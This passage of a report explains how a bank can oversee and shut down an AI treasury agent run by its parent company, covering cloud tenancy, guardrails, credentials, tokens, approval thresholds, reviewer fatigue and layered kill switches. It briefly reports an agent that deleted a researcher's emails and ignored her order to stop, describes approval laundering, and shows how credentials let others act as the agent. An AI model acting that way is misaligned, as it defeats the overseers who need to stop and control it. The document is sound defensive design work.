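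A separate tenant is a space in the cloud service where the bank controls every level of administration. On AWS, this is a separate organisation whose management account belongs to the bank. The bank appoints the root administrator, signs its own contract with the cloud company and holds its own encryption keys. According to AWS, organisations have no built-in access to one another, and a mistake in one does not affect the others. The parent can do only what the bank allows, such as using its agent to call the bank's gateway.

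Sharing an email system or staff with the parent can undo this separation. If the email address for resetting the root password is on the parent's mail system, the parent's mail administrators may be able to take over the account. A cloud administrator whom the bank borrows from the parent may find it hard to refuse an instruction from the parent's head of technology.

| Arrangement | Root administrator | What the parent can still do |
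|---|---|---|
| Labelled space in the parent's account | Parent | Read, change or delete everything, including the policy engine |
| Member account | Parent | Enter the account, restrict the bank's administrators and impose filters on the bank's models |
| Separate tenant | Bank | Use whatever access the bank has granted and any credential the parent holds |

The parent can pay the bank's cloud bill even if the two companies have separate tenants. In November 2025, AWS launched Billing Transfer, which lets one management account pay for several organisations while each keeps control of its own security (AWS, 2025). Once the bank accepts the parent's invitation, the parent receives the bank's invoices and can analyse its cloud costs, but paying the bill does not entitle it to access the bank's account. Either company can withdraw at any time (AWS, 2025). The bank no longer receives the invoices,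 loses access to its past cost data unless it downloads them first, and sees only the cost data the parent chooses to show it.

### A filter that the parent owns

Many groups will keep the bank in a member account, if only because the parent wants the same safeguards everywhere. On 3 April 2026, AWS made such safeguards much easier to impose. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes a way to enforce one filter across all of an organisation's accounts. Amazon Bedrock is the company's service for using rented models, and a guardrail is its name for a filter. In the invented group, it would work like this:

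1. The parent creates a guardrail in its management account. The guardrail can block harmful content, banned topics, particular words or personal information, and can check whether the source documents support an answer.
2. The parent saves a numbered version, which member accounts cannot modify.
3. The parent writes a policy that names this version and attaches it to the whole organisation, a group of accounts or a single account.
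4. Bedrock applies the guardrail to every model call from those accounts, whatever the agent's software requests.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples* states that a policy can only use a guardrail from the management account, so the bank's compliance team could not write the filter that the whole organisation enforces.

The bank can add a filter to its own account, and the agent's software can request another for a single call. According to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), all of these filters apply, and the most restrictive setting prevails. The bank can see which filter the parent has imposed. This resembles the arrangement for payment limits in which each company can tighten the limit but neither can loosen the other's.

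For a small bank, the parent's guardrail may well be an improvement. If a bank employee builds an agent and forgets to filter out customers' personal data, the parent's filter still catches it. The parent's specialists probably write better filters than the bank could, and nobody at the bank can switch them off by accident.

A filter that is too strict is harder for the bank to deal with. Suppose the parent bans agents from discussing liquidity problems because it does not want them discussing the group's finances. If the bank used an agent to draft reports to its supervisor, the agent would fail when the bank fell below its £400m floor. The bank's administrators could not lift the ban, so employees would have to write the report themselves.

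A typing error in the parent's policy could also stop every agent the bank runs on Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* warns that the accounts cannot use Bedrock's models at all if the policy contains the wrong guardrail identifier. Calls from the bank's account also count towards the bank's own guardrail quota, so a busy agent might reach the limit because of a filter the bank did not choose.

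The parent's guardrail can't loosen the bank's own filter, but an administrator from the parent can enter the member account and remove the filter. Under a setting called Selective, the filter checks only the passages that the calling software has marked, so the parent decides what is checked if it writes that software. The bank should choose Comprehensive, which checks everything. It also has to set up the filter in every AWS region, since a guardrail works only in the region where it exists, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*.

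The same feature favours the bank if the bank holds the management account. The bank could put the parent's agent in a member account of the bank's organisation and let the parent's developers administer that account. The developers could change the agent's code and prompt, but every Bedrock call would still pass through the bank's filter. An insurer could use this arrangement to check a claims agent's letters to customers.

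The treasury agent would benefit much less, because a text filter would pass a well-formed order for £40m. The filter also covers only Bedrock calls from the organisation's own accounts. If the parent ran the agent in its own organisation, or connected it directly to a model provider, the bank's guardrail would never receive the text.

### Who can sign in as the agent

A company that administers a cloud account has power over the software that runs there, but signing in as the agent requires a credential, which a company in another tenant may hold. For example, Microsoft's identity service, Entra, has a system for agents called Entra Agent ID, which can create agents in one company's tenant from a template in another's. Microsoft calls the template an agent identity blueprint. When a tenant adds a blueprint, Entra creates a local record of it, the blueprint principal, which can then create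 the agent identities under which individual agents work.

If the parent published a blueprint for its treasury agent and the bank added it, the parts would be divided as follows:

| Object | What it does | Tenant | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Defines the agents and holds their credential | Parent's | Parent |
| Blueprint principal | Represents the blueprint locally and creates agents | Bank's | The bank grants its permissions and can disable or delete it; the parent can sign in as it |
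| Agent identity | Serves as the account of one agent | Bank's | The bank can disable it; the parent can sign in as it |

Only the blueprint has a credential. To make a payment, the agent's software presents that credential to Entra and receives a token for one agent identity. It then exchanges this token for another that the payment system accepts. The security firm Compass Security tested the system and could not add a credential directly to a principal or an agent identity. This restriction prevents people in the bank's tenant from secretly attaching their own password to the agent, but it also means that the agent there has no credential except the parent's.

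#### Inherited permissions

The credential alone does not let the agent do anything in the bank's tenant. In Microsoft's design, the blueprint's developer declares which permissions the agent needs and which systems' permissions its agents may inherit. A tenant administrator then decides whether to grant the permissions to the principal. Once the administrator grants an inheritable permission, every present and future agent from that blueprint receives it.

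An administrator at the invented bank might grant the principal permission to submit payments. The treasury agent inherits that permission, and so does any other agent the parent later creates from the same blueprint in the bank's tenant. The principal also automatically gets the ability to create up to 250 agents. Microsoft does not let the bank revoke this ability, so the bank can only disable or remove the principal itself.

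Inherited permissions are also easy to overlook. Entra adds them when it issues a token, so the Entra admin centre does not show them on the agent's own record. An administrator could open a new agent's record and find no payment permission, even though the agent can make payments. To find out what the agent can do, the administrator has to compare the blueprint's settings with the permissions on the principal, or inspect a token.

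The developer can exclude sensitive permissions from inheritance. Microsoft gives the example of an agent for privileged operations, where an administrator must approve each installation separately. The bank should require the same for payment permissions. An administrator would then have to grant the permission specifically to the treasury agent, and a second agent would start without it.

#### What the parent's credential can do

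*Entra Agent ID*, a series by the monitoring company Datadog's research team, Datadog Security Labs, showed in June 2026 that an intruder who controlled a blueprint in a corporate tenant could also control its agents in a subsidiary's tenant. A parent that publishes a blueprint has this control from the start, so giving the subsidiary a separate tenant does not remove the parent's control if the parent holds the credential.

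The parent's treasury team could, for example, write a second program with a different prompt and have it sign in as the treasury agent. The bank's systems would receive a valid token for a known agent. If a gateway checked every payment, the £400m floor and the £5m daily limit would still apply. But the program could use up the day's £5m and read anything the agent may read, and all of this would appear in the bank's records as the agent's activity.

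The bank would have difficulty noticing this because, according to Datadog Security Labs, the credentials of an outside blueprint do not appear in the tenant that uses it. Entra's sign-in logs record the type of credential used, so the bank could discover that the parent used a simple password instead of a safer certificate. The logs do not show a spare credential that nobody has used.

The bank can still remove the blueprint from its tenant by deleting the principal, and the parent can't restore it without the consent of someone at the bank. The bank should limit who can give that consent, because Entra can allow ordinary employees to add outside agents when they first sign in to them. When Datadog Security Labs described deletion in July 2026, it took some technical skill because administrators could delete an agent only through a programming interface. They could disable one with a button,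 which is faster in an emergency (see "Refusing single actions and shutting the agent down").

Deleting the principal is too blunt for everyday control because it removes every agent that depends on the blueprint, including those that work properly. The bank also cannot use it to keep the treasury agent while excluding the parent's staff.

### Moving the credential to the bank

Datadog Security Labs suggests creating a new version of an outside blueprint in the local tenant. The parent could send the bank the blueprint's settings as a file, and the bank's administrator could review them and create the blueprint. The credential would then be in the bank's tenant. Microsoft advises companies to store blueprint definitions and permission settings as they do program code, so the parent may already have such a file.

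If the parent continues to run the agent, its software still needs tokens. Handing the parent a copy of the credential would defeat the purpose. The bank could instead run a small service that holds the credential and gives out tokens:

1. The parent's software asks the bank's service for a token, identifying itself with a credential that the bank can reject at any time.
2. The service checks that the bank currently allows the treasury agent to work.
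3. The service presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and obtains a token for that agent and the payment gateway only.
4. The parent's software receives the token, but never the credential.

The parent can no longer create agents in the bank's tenant or obtain a token for a system that the bank has not approved. The bank still can't tell whether a token request comes from the approved agent or from another program that the parent wrote. To find out, it would have to run the agent itself or obtain separate evidence of the agent's configuration.

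Microsoft recommends managed identities for agents in regular use. With a managed identity, the cloud service authenticates software running on a particular resource, such as a virtual machine, so nobody has to store a password and credential theft is less likely. But whoever administers the machine can generally run other software there and obtain tokens for the same identity. If the parent administers the machine, a managed identity would effectively return the credential to the parent, even though an auditor would find no password. The bank should therefore administer both the blueprint and the machine.

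The bank also has to examine the roles in its own tenant. Compass Security used various roles and permissions in about 460 attempts to change blueprints, principals and agents, and 60 succeeded. A blueprint's owner, or anyone with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role, could make every change to the blueprint that the firm tested, including adding credentials. A parent employee who held any of these positions in the bank's tenant would control the agent much as before. A sponsor, whom Microsoft defines as the person accountable for an agent's purpose, could only add more sponsors. The parent's product manager could therefore be a sponsor without controlling the agent, although the bank should also name one of its own officers as a sponsor.

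### What a token should permit and contain

A token should work only for the systems and actions the agent needs. Microsoft blocks some powerful permissions for agents, but the bank can't rely on these blocks to keep tokens this limited. When Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent, Entra accepted 944, including several that the firm considers dangerous.

A narrow token would let the treasury agent only read the balance and submit payments through the gateway. It would not give the agent access to the bank's email system or customer records. Permission to submit payments normally doesn't limit their size, so the bank still needs the policy engine.

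Tokens should also expire quickly. One of Compass Security's sample tokens was valid for about ten minutes, while one published by Datadog Security Labs lasted about an hour. A shorter lifetime leaves less time to misuse a token copied from a log. It also lets the bank cut off the agent sooner in a dispute with the parent, because a token that Entra has already issued may continue to work until it expires. If the bank's service stopped issuing tokens at 6pm, an agent with a new ten-minute token might be able to send requests until 6.10pm, unless the gateway rejected them.

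A short token lifetime doesn't protect the bank from a parent that holds the credential, because the parent can get a new token whenever the old one expires. The bank has to move the credential out of the parent's control first. A very short lifetime also makes the agent depend more on the bank's token service. If the service failed for half an hour, an agent with ten-minute tokens would stop, and the bank's staff would have to move cash by hand.

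The last requirement is that a token should name both the agent and the company it acts for. Compass Security's sample token contains identifiers for the agent, its blueprint and the tenant. If each group company has its own tenant, the gateway can use the tenant identifier to distinguish the bank's treasury agent from one at a sister company. If the companies share a tenant, the gateway needs another way to distinguish them.

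Suppose the parent runs one treasury program for the bank and a sister insurer, and the program accidentally uses the insurer's token to request a payment from the bank's account. The gateway can't detect the mistake if the token names only the treasury program. If the token also names the insurer, the gateway can reject the request because the account belongs to the bank.

Because the agent acts in the bank's name, its token names the bank even when the parent tells it to send £40m. To record where the instruction came from, the bank would need a separate field, such as one identifying the parent's employee who wrote the request. The gateway should trust that field only if a system outside the agent supplied it, since a language model could fill it with any name it had read.

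### Encryption keys held by the bank

If the blueprint signs in with a certificate, the bank needs a private key to prove that the request is genuine. The bank also needs keys to encrypt stored data, such as the agent's memory or the bank's payment history, so that only someone with access to those keys can read it.

Microsoft advises replacing certificates at least once a year and keeping their private keys in its key storage service or a hardware security module, a device that can use a key without releasing it. For the bank, it matters just as much whose account contains the storage service. If the keys are in a member account, the parent's administrators can probably enter it and give themselves permission to use the keys, even if a contract describes the keys as the bank's. The keys should be in a tenant where the bank is the root administrator, and the bank should decide which software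 may use each key.

Encryption protects stored data better than data in use. A treasury agent that runs on the parent's machines has to receive the balance in readable form before the model can calculate with it, so the parent could record the figure then. Keys held by the bank would still prevent the parent's database administrators from browsing years of payment records. If the bank later had a dispute with its parent, it could withdraw access to the key and make the stored copies unreadable, though not any copies that the parent had already decrypted.

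Holding the keys alone also creates a risk for the bank. If it loses the only copy of a data key, it loses the data too, and the parent can't help. The bank therefore needs a backup of the key outside the parent's systems, and more than one officer who can recover it.

### Cost, and what happens if the group breaks up

AWS advises most customers to use a single organisation. According to its comparison of single and multiple organisations, separate organisations lose volume discounts across accounts, can't easily share networks and other resources, and duplicate work on governance, security and operations. AWS recognises exceptions for independent subsidiaries and for industries such as banking where the law requires strict separation. Its example is a financial company whose retail bank, investment bank and insurer each have their own regulator and their own organisation. AWS gives no figures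 for the extra cost.

The invented bank is too small for the ring-fencing rules, so no law requires it to have its own organisation. The general advice still may not suit it, because that advice mainly concerns groups balancing efficiency against the spread of mistakes and security incidents, and doesn't cover a subsidiary that may have to refuse its parent. For such a subsidiary, some of the drawbacks AWS lists are partly benefits. For example, a separate organisation needs its own audit trail, which a bank would want anyway.

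The bank can limit the expense by separating only what it needs to control. Its own tenant could contain the gateway, the policy engine, the token service and the keys, while the parent continues to run the agent. Someone still has to install updates, review access and respond to alarms in that tenant. A bank without staff to do this could again use an independent supplier.

The case for moving everything is stronger for an insurer's claims agent than for the bank's treasury agent, where the smaller arrangement is probably enough. If the claims agent ran in the insurer's account, the insurer's staff could read its prompt and see which model it called, and the parent could not change either without their help. But the insurer would also have to operate the agent, and a small firm might do this worse than its parent.

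Separate organisations also create work for the parent. AWS's *Multiple organizations* notes that a company must do extra work or use customised software to apply central standards in each organisation. A parent with a legal duty to apply anti-money-laundering controls throughout its group would have to send those controls to the bank and check that the bank had installed them. This would be slower than imposing them from a management account, but the bank's officers would see each change before it took effect.

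Separation is more useful if the parent sells the bank or gets into difficulty. TSB depended on Lloyds' computer systems for almost four years after it left the group. AWS recommends a separate organisation for any part of a business that a company might sell, because the seller can then hand over the accounts and bills more easily.

A bank with only a member account can still leave its parent's organisation. Since November 2025, AWS has let customers transfer an account directly from one organisation to another (AWS, 2025). Previously, the account first had to operate alone, with its own payment method, contact details and support plan. In its *Best practices* on billing, AWS warns companies that split off subsidiaries to expect to rebuild organisation-wide settings. After a transfer, for instance, the bank would have to replace the parent's guardrail or do without it.

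AWS describes a company that had to move accounts between organisations while its systems were running. When resource shares tied to the old organisation broke, most workloads continued, but the software that managed them lost access. AWS and the company spent two weeks designing and testing a solution that used temporary shares during the move and then restored the original ones. If this happened to a bank, its agent might keep making payments while administrators could not change or inspect it. Removing temporary permissions would matter more to a bank than to most companies, because any left in place could give a former parent access to the bank's accounts. The bank should also delete any administrator role that the former parent's staff can still use.

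If the parent sells the bank while the treasury agent still depends on the parent's blueprint, the former parent can sign in as the agent until the bank deletes the principal. Deleting it stops the agent, so the bank must either lose the service or leave an outside company able to request payments. If the bank has its own blueprint, it can reject the former parent's software and connect a replacement to the same agent identity, permissions and gateway. It would still need a new supplier for the agent's code and model access, and continuity law may give it time to find one ("Why a subsidiary that answers for a service needs to control it").

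## Refusing single actions and shutting the agent down

The invented bank can stop the parent's agent through its gateway and credentials, but someone at the bank has to decide when to do so. A veto blocks one proposed action or change, as when an officer rejects a £15m transfer to the parent, and the agent carries on with its other work. A shutdown stops the whole agent or all its ability to act, which the bank needs if the agent starts paying the same invoice over and over.

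The subsidiary can take its time deciding whether to veto a payment, because the money stays in the bank while the payment awaits approval. It has to be able to shut the agent down quickly, though, since a faulty agent keeps making payments until someone stops it.

### Three forms of veto

The bank could require approval before every action, require it only above a threshold, or let actions go ahead unless an officer objects within a time limit. The choice matters most when the officer says nothing:

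| Form of veto | What silence means | What the officer reviews | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Refusal | Everything | The agent stops whenever no officer is available |
| Approval above a threshold | Consent below the threshold, refusal above it | The exceptions | Harm can come from actions below the threshold |
| Right to object within a time limit | Consent once the time runs out | Whatever the officer chooses to read | An action can go ahead although nobody has looked at it |

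The bank's £5m daily limit on payments to group companies is a threshold. If no officer answers the agent's request for the other £15m, the money stays in the bank.

A right to object gives the bank less protection than it seems to, because an action goes ahead if nobody objects in time. With a two-hour limit, a request sent at 6pm on Friday goes through at 8pm, even if the only officer who could object hasn't seen it. The period should therefore start when an officer on duty opens the notice. It must also end before the payment leaves, because afterwards the bank can only ask for its money back. A right to object is best kept for actions that the bank can easily reverse, such as moving cash between two of its own accounts.

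Thresholds fail when the harm is spread over several actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action being approved may not contain the information the approver needs. Suppose the agent reads a forged email and updates a supplier's account number, which needs no approval. The next day it tries to pay the supplier's usual invoice. An officer who sees only the invoice has no reason to refuse the payment. The bank could require approval for the first payment to any changed account, and show the officer when and why the account number changed.

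### How much work each form creates

Suppose the bank extends the treasury agent to supplier payments, so that it takes 2,000 actions a day. An officer needs three minutes to review one properly:

- Approval before each action: 2,000 × 3 minutes = 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours a day.
- Approval of the 4% of actions above a threshold: 80 × 3 minutes = 240 minutes, or four hours a day.

The bank would need 14 officers working 7.5 hours each to approve every action, but approving only the exceptions would take one officer about half a day. Each additional percentage point of actions above the threshold would add an hour. If the officer instead has a right to object, the time required depends on how long the officer chooses to spend on the notices, but even 15 seconds on each would total more than eight hours.

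The 4% is an assumption and may be too low. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites measurements of two agent systems that were almost equally accurate when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%. At the bank's volume, reviewing those shares would take about 30 and 39 hours a day. The comparison is loose, because the bank needs an officer to catch only the serious mistakes that its policy engine can't detect. But the bank should measure how many requests cross the threshold before deciding how many officers it needs.

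### How carefully people review

The calculation also assumes that an officer who spends three minutes on a request will notice what is wrong with it. Recent studies give reasons to doubt this.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of whether people refuse dangerous actions when an agent asks for permission. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. A bank officer who handles 80 requests a day would pass that point well before the end of the day.

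Anthropic was arguing for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no systems of their own at risk, and a bank officer has much better reasons to be careful. But ordinary users of Claude Code also approve 97% of permission requests, while they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Plans may just give people more to disagree with, but the difference suggests the officer might do better with one list of the evening's proposed payments and their total than with a series of separate requests.

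Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached. They spent 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, about eight seconds each. At that speed, one officer could get through all 2,000 of the agent's actions in under four and a half hours. The bank would appear to have approved everything, although nobody had examined much of it.

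People who receive fewer approval requests don't necessarily review them more carefully. Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules for the assistant, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The group asked to approve every action let through only 40%. Yan is cautious about this comparison because each person's rules determined which requests they saw.

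*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), by contrast, finds that an agent is safest when it refers only some of its actions to a person, because reviewers tire and start to approve by reflex. Both results may be right, since Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions, which is hardly enough to tire anyone, while the bank's officer would make 80 every day. The bank should therefore use thresholds, but turn as many of them as possible into flat prohibitions like the £400m floor, which don't depend on anyone's attention.

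Experience and better displays help less than one might hope. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people doing programming tasks with an agent. They were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure, and they ran generic checks that could not have exposed those defects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

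A bad approval screen can do harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and traced 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 of those cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same cases, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A payment order full of account codes would be about as uninformative to a bank officer.

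### Approving the £15m

The bank can build the approval step so that it depends less on the officer's alertness. After the agent has sent £5m and asked to send another £15m, the step could work like this:

1. The gateway stores the request exactly as the agent made it, and the agent can't edit it.
2. The officer sees the bank's own ledger figures for the balance and the day's total, before and after the payment.
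3. The officer approves or refuses. If nobody has answered by the end of the day, the request lapses.
4. If the officer approves, the engine checks the bank's rules again and the gateway sends the stored request.

The gateway sends the payment itself because the agent might change the amount or recipient if it could resubmit the payment after approval. This is an example of approval laundering, in which a system carries out a different action from the one the user approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research by Wang (2026) on this problem.

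The second check stops a transfer that would take the bank below the floor. If the bank pays suppliers £2m while the officer is deciding, it has £413m instead of £415m. The transfer would then leave £398m, so the engine refuses it even though the officer has approved it.

The bank should also test its officers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, recommends mixing known errors into the real requests and measuring how many the reviewers catch. The bank could use a duplicate invoice with a new number, which the gateway would discard whatever the officer decided. A transfer that breaches the £400m floor would not work as a test, because the engine would refuse it before any officer saw it. The framework also recommends setting a maximum workload for reviewers. If 200 requests arrive on a day when the officer can handle 80,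 the gateway should pause the agent's less urgent work so that the officer does not have to rush.

The bank shouldn't let software raise a threshold just because an officer has approved the last 50 requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review under time pressure, so a run of approvals may only show habit. An automated reviewer like Anthropic's could assist the officer, but, like a text filter, it would probably let through a well-formed transfer to the parent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

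### An officer who also works for the parent

Small subsidiaries often share senior staff with their parents. Suppose the bank's treasurer is also deputy to the group treasurer, whose team wrote the instruction to leave only £380m in the bank. The £15m request then goes to someone who works for the person who wants the money. If the bank's treasurer approves it, the bank's records will show approval by its own officer, even though the parent has in effect approved its own request.

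There seems to be no published guidance on how such officers should approve an AI agent's actions. A reasonable test is that nobody at the parent could overrule the officer's refusal or damage their career over it, and the deputy group treasurer does not pass this test.

The bank can safely let officers who also work for the parent order a refusal or a shutdown, because either one only restricts the agent further. Only approvals and restarts need someone without a post at the parent. The policy engine can enforce this if the bank gives it a list of the officers who hold both jobs, so that it rejects their approval of any payment to a group company. The list has to come from the bank's own staff records, and someone must update it when people change jobs.

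A very small bank may have no other qualified officer. An independent director could then decide on payments to the group, which should be few, while the treasurer deals with suppliers. This arrangement is limited because the parent owns the bank and can usually replace its directors, which software can't prevent. Replacing them takes longer than an evening, though, and the bank's supervisor would probably ask why it had happened.

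### Disagreement in an emergency

Suppose a sister company will default tonight unless the bank sends it £15m, and the bank's officer refuses or can't be reached. Silence counts as refusal, so the money stays in the bank. The parent may find this intolerable and ask for the right to override the officer after half an hour. But the parent could then wait out every refusal, and the bank would have no veto.

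The bank can give the parent a quick answer without letting it make the decision. If the first officer doesn't reply within 15 minutes, the gateway could call a second, and then two directors who hold no post at the parent. If they approve, the payment goes through. To send more than £15m, they must also lower the bank's own floor for the night and record their reasons. They could not lower the floor if it were a legal minimum.

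If both companies have a veto, they can deadlock over an action that has to happen. For example, the parent's fraud team might block a batch of customers' withdrawals that the bank is sure are genuine. Because either company can forbid a payment, the bank can't override the block, and the customers can't get their money. If the companies have agreed that the parent's emergency limits expire after a few hours, the deadlock ends by itself.

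### The layers of a shutdown

Shutdown must not depend on the agent's cooperation: Yan describes an agent that deleted messages from a safety researcher's inbox and did not stop when she told it to. The bank can stop the agent from outside at five layers, and should normally use them in this order:

| Layer | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all calls at the gateway | Every action through the gateway | Actions by any other route |
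| Revoke tokens | New sign-ins | Requests that use tokens already issued |
| Disable the identity | Sign-ins by that agent, whoever requests them | Requests that use tokens already issued, and replacement agents |
| Stop the hosting | The agent's software | Payments already in the queue, and copies running elsewhere |
| Withdraw the keys | Use of the certificate and of encrypted data | Requests with existing tokens, and use of data already decrypted |

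The gateway comes first because a single prohibition there takes effect within seconds and is just as easy to remove. The agent's software keeps running and may repeat its requests, but the agent can't pay anyone.

The next two layers deal with routes around the gateway. If the parent has connected the agent directly to the bank's document store, for instance, a block at the gateway doesn't prevent it from reading customers' files. The bank also has to cut off the agent's access to the document store.

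The bank can't stop the hosting if the agent runs on the parent's machines. But a shutdown only has to remove the agent's ability to act, and an agent that can't sign in to any of the bank's systems can do little to the bank. An insurer that runs its claims agent in its own account should also stop the hosting, after saving a copy of the agent's memory for the investigation.

Withdrawing keys comes last because other software and the people investigating the fault may need the same keys. The bank should suspend access to the keys rather than delete them.

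### Tokens that the agent already has

Revoking tokens does not stop the agent immediately, because the token it already holds works until it expires. Suppose tokens last an hour and the agent collects a new one just before 6pm, when the bank's service stops issuing them. If the agent makes two payments a minute of £20,000 each and nothing else stops it, it can send 120 more payments, worth £2.4m, before its token expires.

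An hour is a realistic token lifetime for Entra. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) gives 60 or 90 minutes as usual. The agent could make 180 payments with a 90-minute token, but only 20 with one of the ten-minute tokens described earlier.

The delay occurs because a system that receives an Entra token verifies the token's signature and expiry date itself, without checking with Entra whether the account is still active. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains that Microsoft first tried shorter token lifetimes, but found that they made services less reliable and did not eliminate the risk. Microsoft then introduced continuous access evaluation, in which Entra notifies the receiving systems when, for example, an administrator disables an account.

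Few systems support continuous access evaluation. Insinuator found support in only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services it could check, and other companies have no public way to add the feature to their own systems. Exchange Online, which Microsoft lists as supported, often took up to five minutes to reject a revoked token. These tests used people's accounts, and coverage for software is narrower. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature covers software only when it sends requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's own services, and doesn't cover managed identities.

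The bank's payment system would therefore get no notice that the bank had disabled the agent. To fix this, the gateway can keep its own list of blocked agents and check it on every call. It would then refuse the agent's next payment even if the agent's token had 59 minutes left. The bank should do the same at any other system where an hour of further access would matter, and use short-lived tokens for the rest.

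### Disabling an agent in Entra

The bank can disable one agent, everything that comes from the same template, or every agent in its tenant. Each has side effects.

Disabling the treasury agent's own identity is the most precise choice, but it leaves the blueprint principal, the bank's local record of the template, able to create another agent. If agents inherit the payment permission and the parent holds the credential, the parent's software could soon have a replacement running. The bank would do better to disable the principal. Microsoft says that this prevents the principal and its agents from signing in but leaves them in place, so the bank can investigate and later restore them. Deletion, by contrast, becomes permanent after 30 days.

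The procedure for disabling the blueprint itself now includes an option called "Disable in all tenants", according to EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation with AI-written summaries. Agents from the same blueprint in other tenants may then fail or lose functions. If the parent's blueprint serves the bank, an insurer and a broker, using this option to stop the bank's agent would also stop the insurer's and the broker's. The parent might well hesitate, or ask the bank to wait until the insurer had finished the day's claims. A fault at the broker could also lead the parent to switch off the bank's agent without warning.

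Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration* makes the same distinction for ordinary applications. Deactivating the application takes effect in every tenant, while disabling sign-in on the local record takes effect only in one. Datadog Security Labs explain that a blueprint is a type of application registration, so the bank can probably rely on the local switch without affecting its sister companies. The problem does not arise if each company has its own blueprint.

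The broadest option is to refuse tokens to every agent in the bank's tenant, including any that the parent creates later. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* provides three rules for this. One covers agents that sign in as themselves, another covers agents with their own user accounts, and a third prevents people from signing in to agents or having agents act on their behalf. The bank needs all three, because the first would not block an agent that uses a treasury employee's permissions.

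Microsoft recommends running the rules in report-only mode first to see what they would block. The bank should do this long before an emergency, because a rule in that mode doesn't block anything. It should also know which other agents the rules would block once enforced, such as one that screens payments for fraud.

### The kill function in algorithmic trading

EU law already requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have an emergency stop. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues, including orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. The UK has kept a copy of the rule under the heading *Resilience of Trading Systems*.

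The rule would apply directly to a subsidiary that is such a firm. For the bank it is only a model, but it requires something the five layers don't provide. They prevent new payments, whereas a trading firm must also be able to withdraw orders it has already sent. If the agent has put 30 payments in the bank's queue before the gateway blocks it, those payments will still go out. The bank therefore needs a way to freeze the queue, and each payment in it should identify the agent and the person or company that gave the instruction.

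*Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's securities markets authority, ESMA, allows a firm with several trading systems to combine switches and procedures, as long as a single decision can withdraw all orders or any subset at once. A bank with five layers could easily fail that standard, for example if one employee controls the gateway, another administers Entra and a third whose help is needed is off duty. One officer should be able to order a shutdown, and software or staff on duty should carry it out at every layer.

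ESMA also expects gradual procedures where a sudden withdrawal could disrupt the market. The bank has a similar reason to be able to stop only part of the agent's work. If the fault concerns transfers to the parent, the officer could block payments to group companies and let depositors' withdrawals continue.

Trading venues must have their own kill function. Under the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, the UK text of another EU rule, a venue must cancel a member's orders if the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself, or after the venue's operator or the authority has suspended trading. A bank that has lost access to its own systems would need the same help. An independent supplier that runs the gateway could hold a second switch and use it on the order of a named bank officer or, if the law allows, the supervisor. The parent could also have a switch,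 provided the parent can't restart what the bank has stopped.

### Leaving the work in a safe state

Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can leave the bank worse off than letting it finish. The bank needs to reach a safe state, in which staff know what the agent has done, no payment will go out twice and nothing urgent has been left undone.

Staff can refuse a payment that the engine hasn't accepted. If the engine has accepted the payment but it hasn't settled, they should freeze and check it. Once it has settled, they can only ask the recipient to return the money.

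The policy engine's daily total has to match the payments actually made. If staff cancel a £3m payment to a group company after the engine has counted it, the engine will hold or refuse payments it should allow unless they also subtract £3m from the total. If they subtract it but the payment has in fact settled, another £3m can leave without approval. An invoice may also be paid twice if an employee sees that it is unpaid and pays it by hand while the agent's payment is still in the queue. Both payments should therefore carry the same reference number, and the payment system should reject the second.

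Longer tasks need a record of their steps. If the agent has sold £10m of bonds to cover the next morning's withdrawals but hasn't yet moved the proceeds to the payment account, staff need to know that one step remains. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that reviewers have the authority to roll back staged actions, which an agent has prepared but not carried out. In the bond example, finishing the task by hand would be cheaper than buying the bonds back.

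Manual work can replace only a small part of what the agent does. Entering 2,000 actions by hand at three minutes each would take 100 hours. If one employee has four hours, the bank can make 80 payments, so it needs a list of payments ranked by urgency. Withdrawals and payments with legal deadlines belong at the top, and the evening transfer to the parent near the bottom. The framework also suggests reserving a share of decisions for people at all times. The bank's staff would then stay in practice and discover problems such as an expired password before an emergency.

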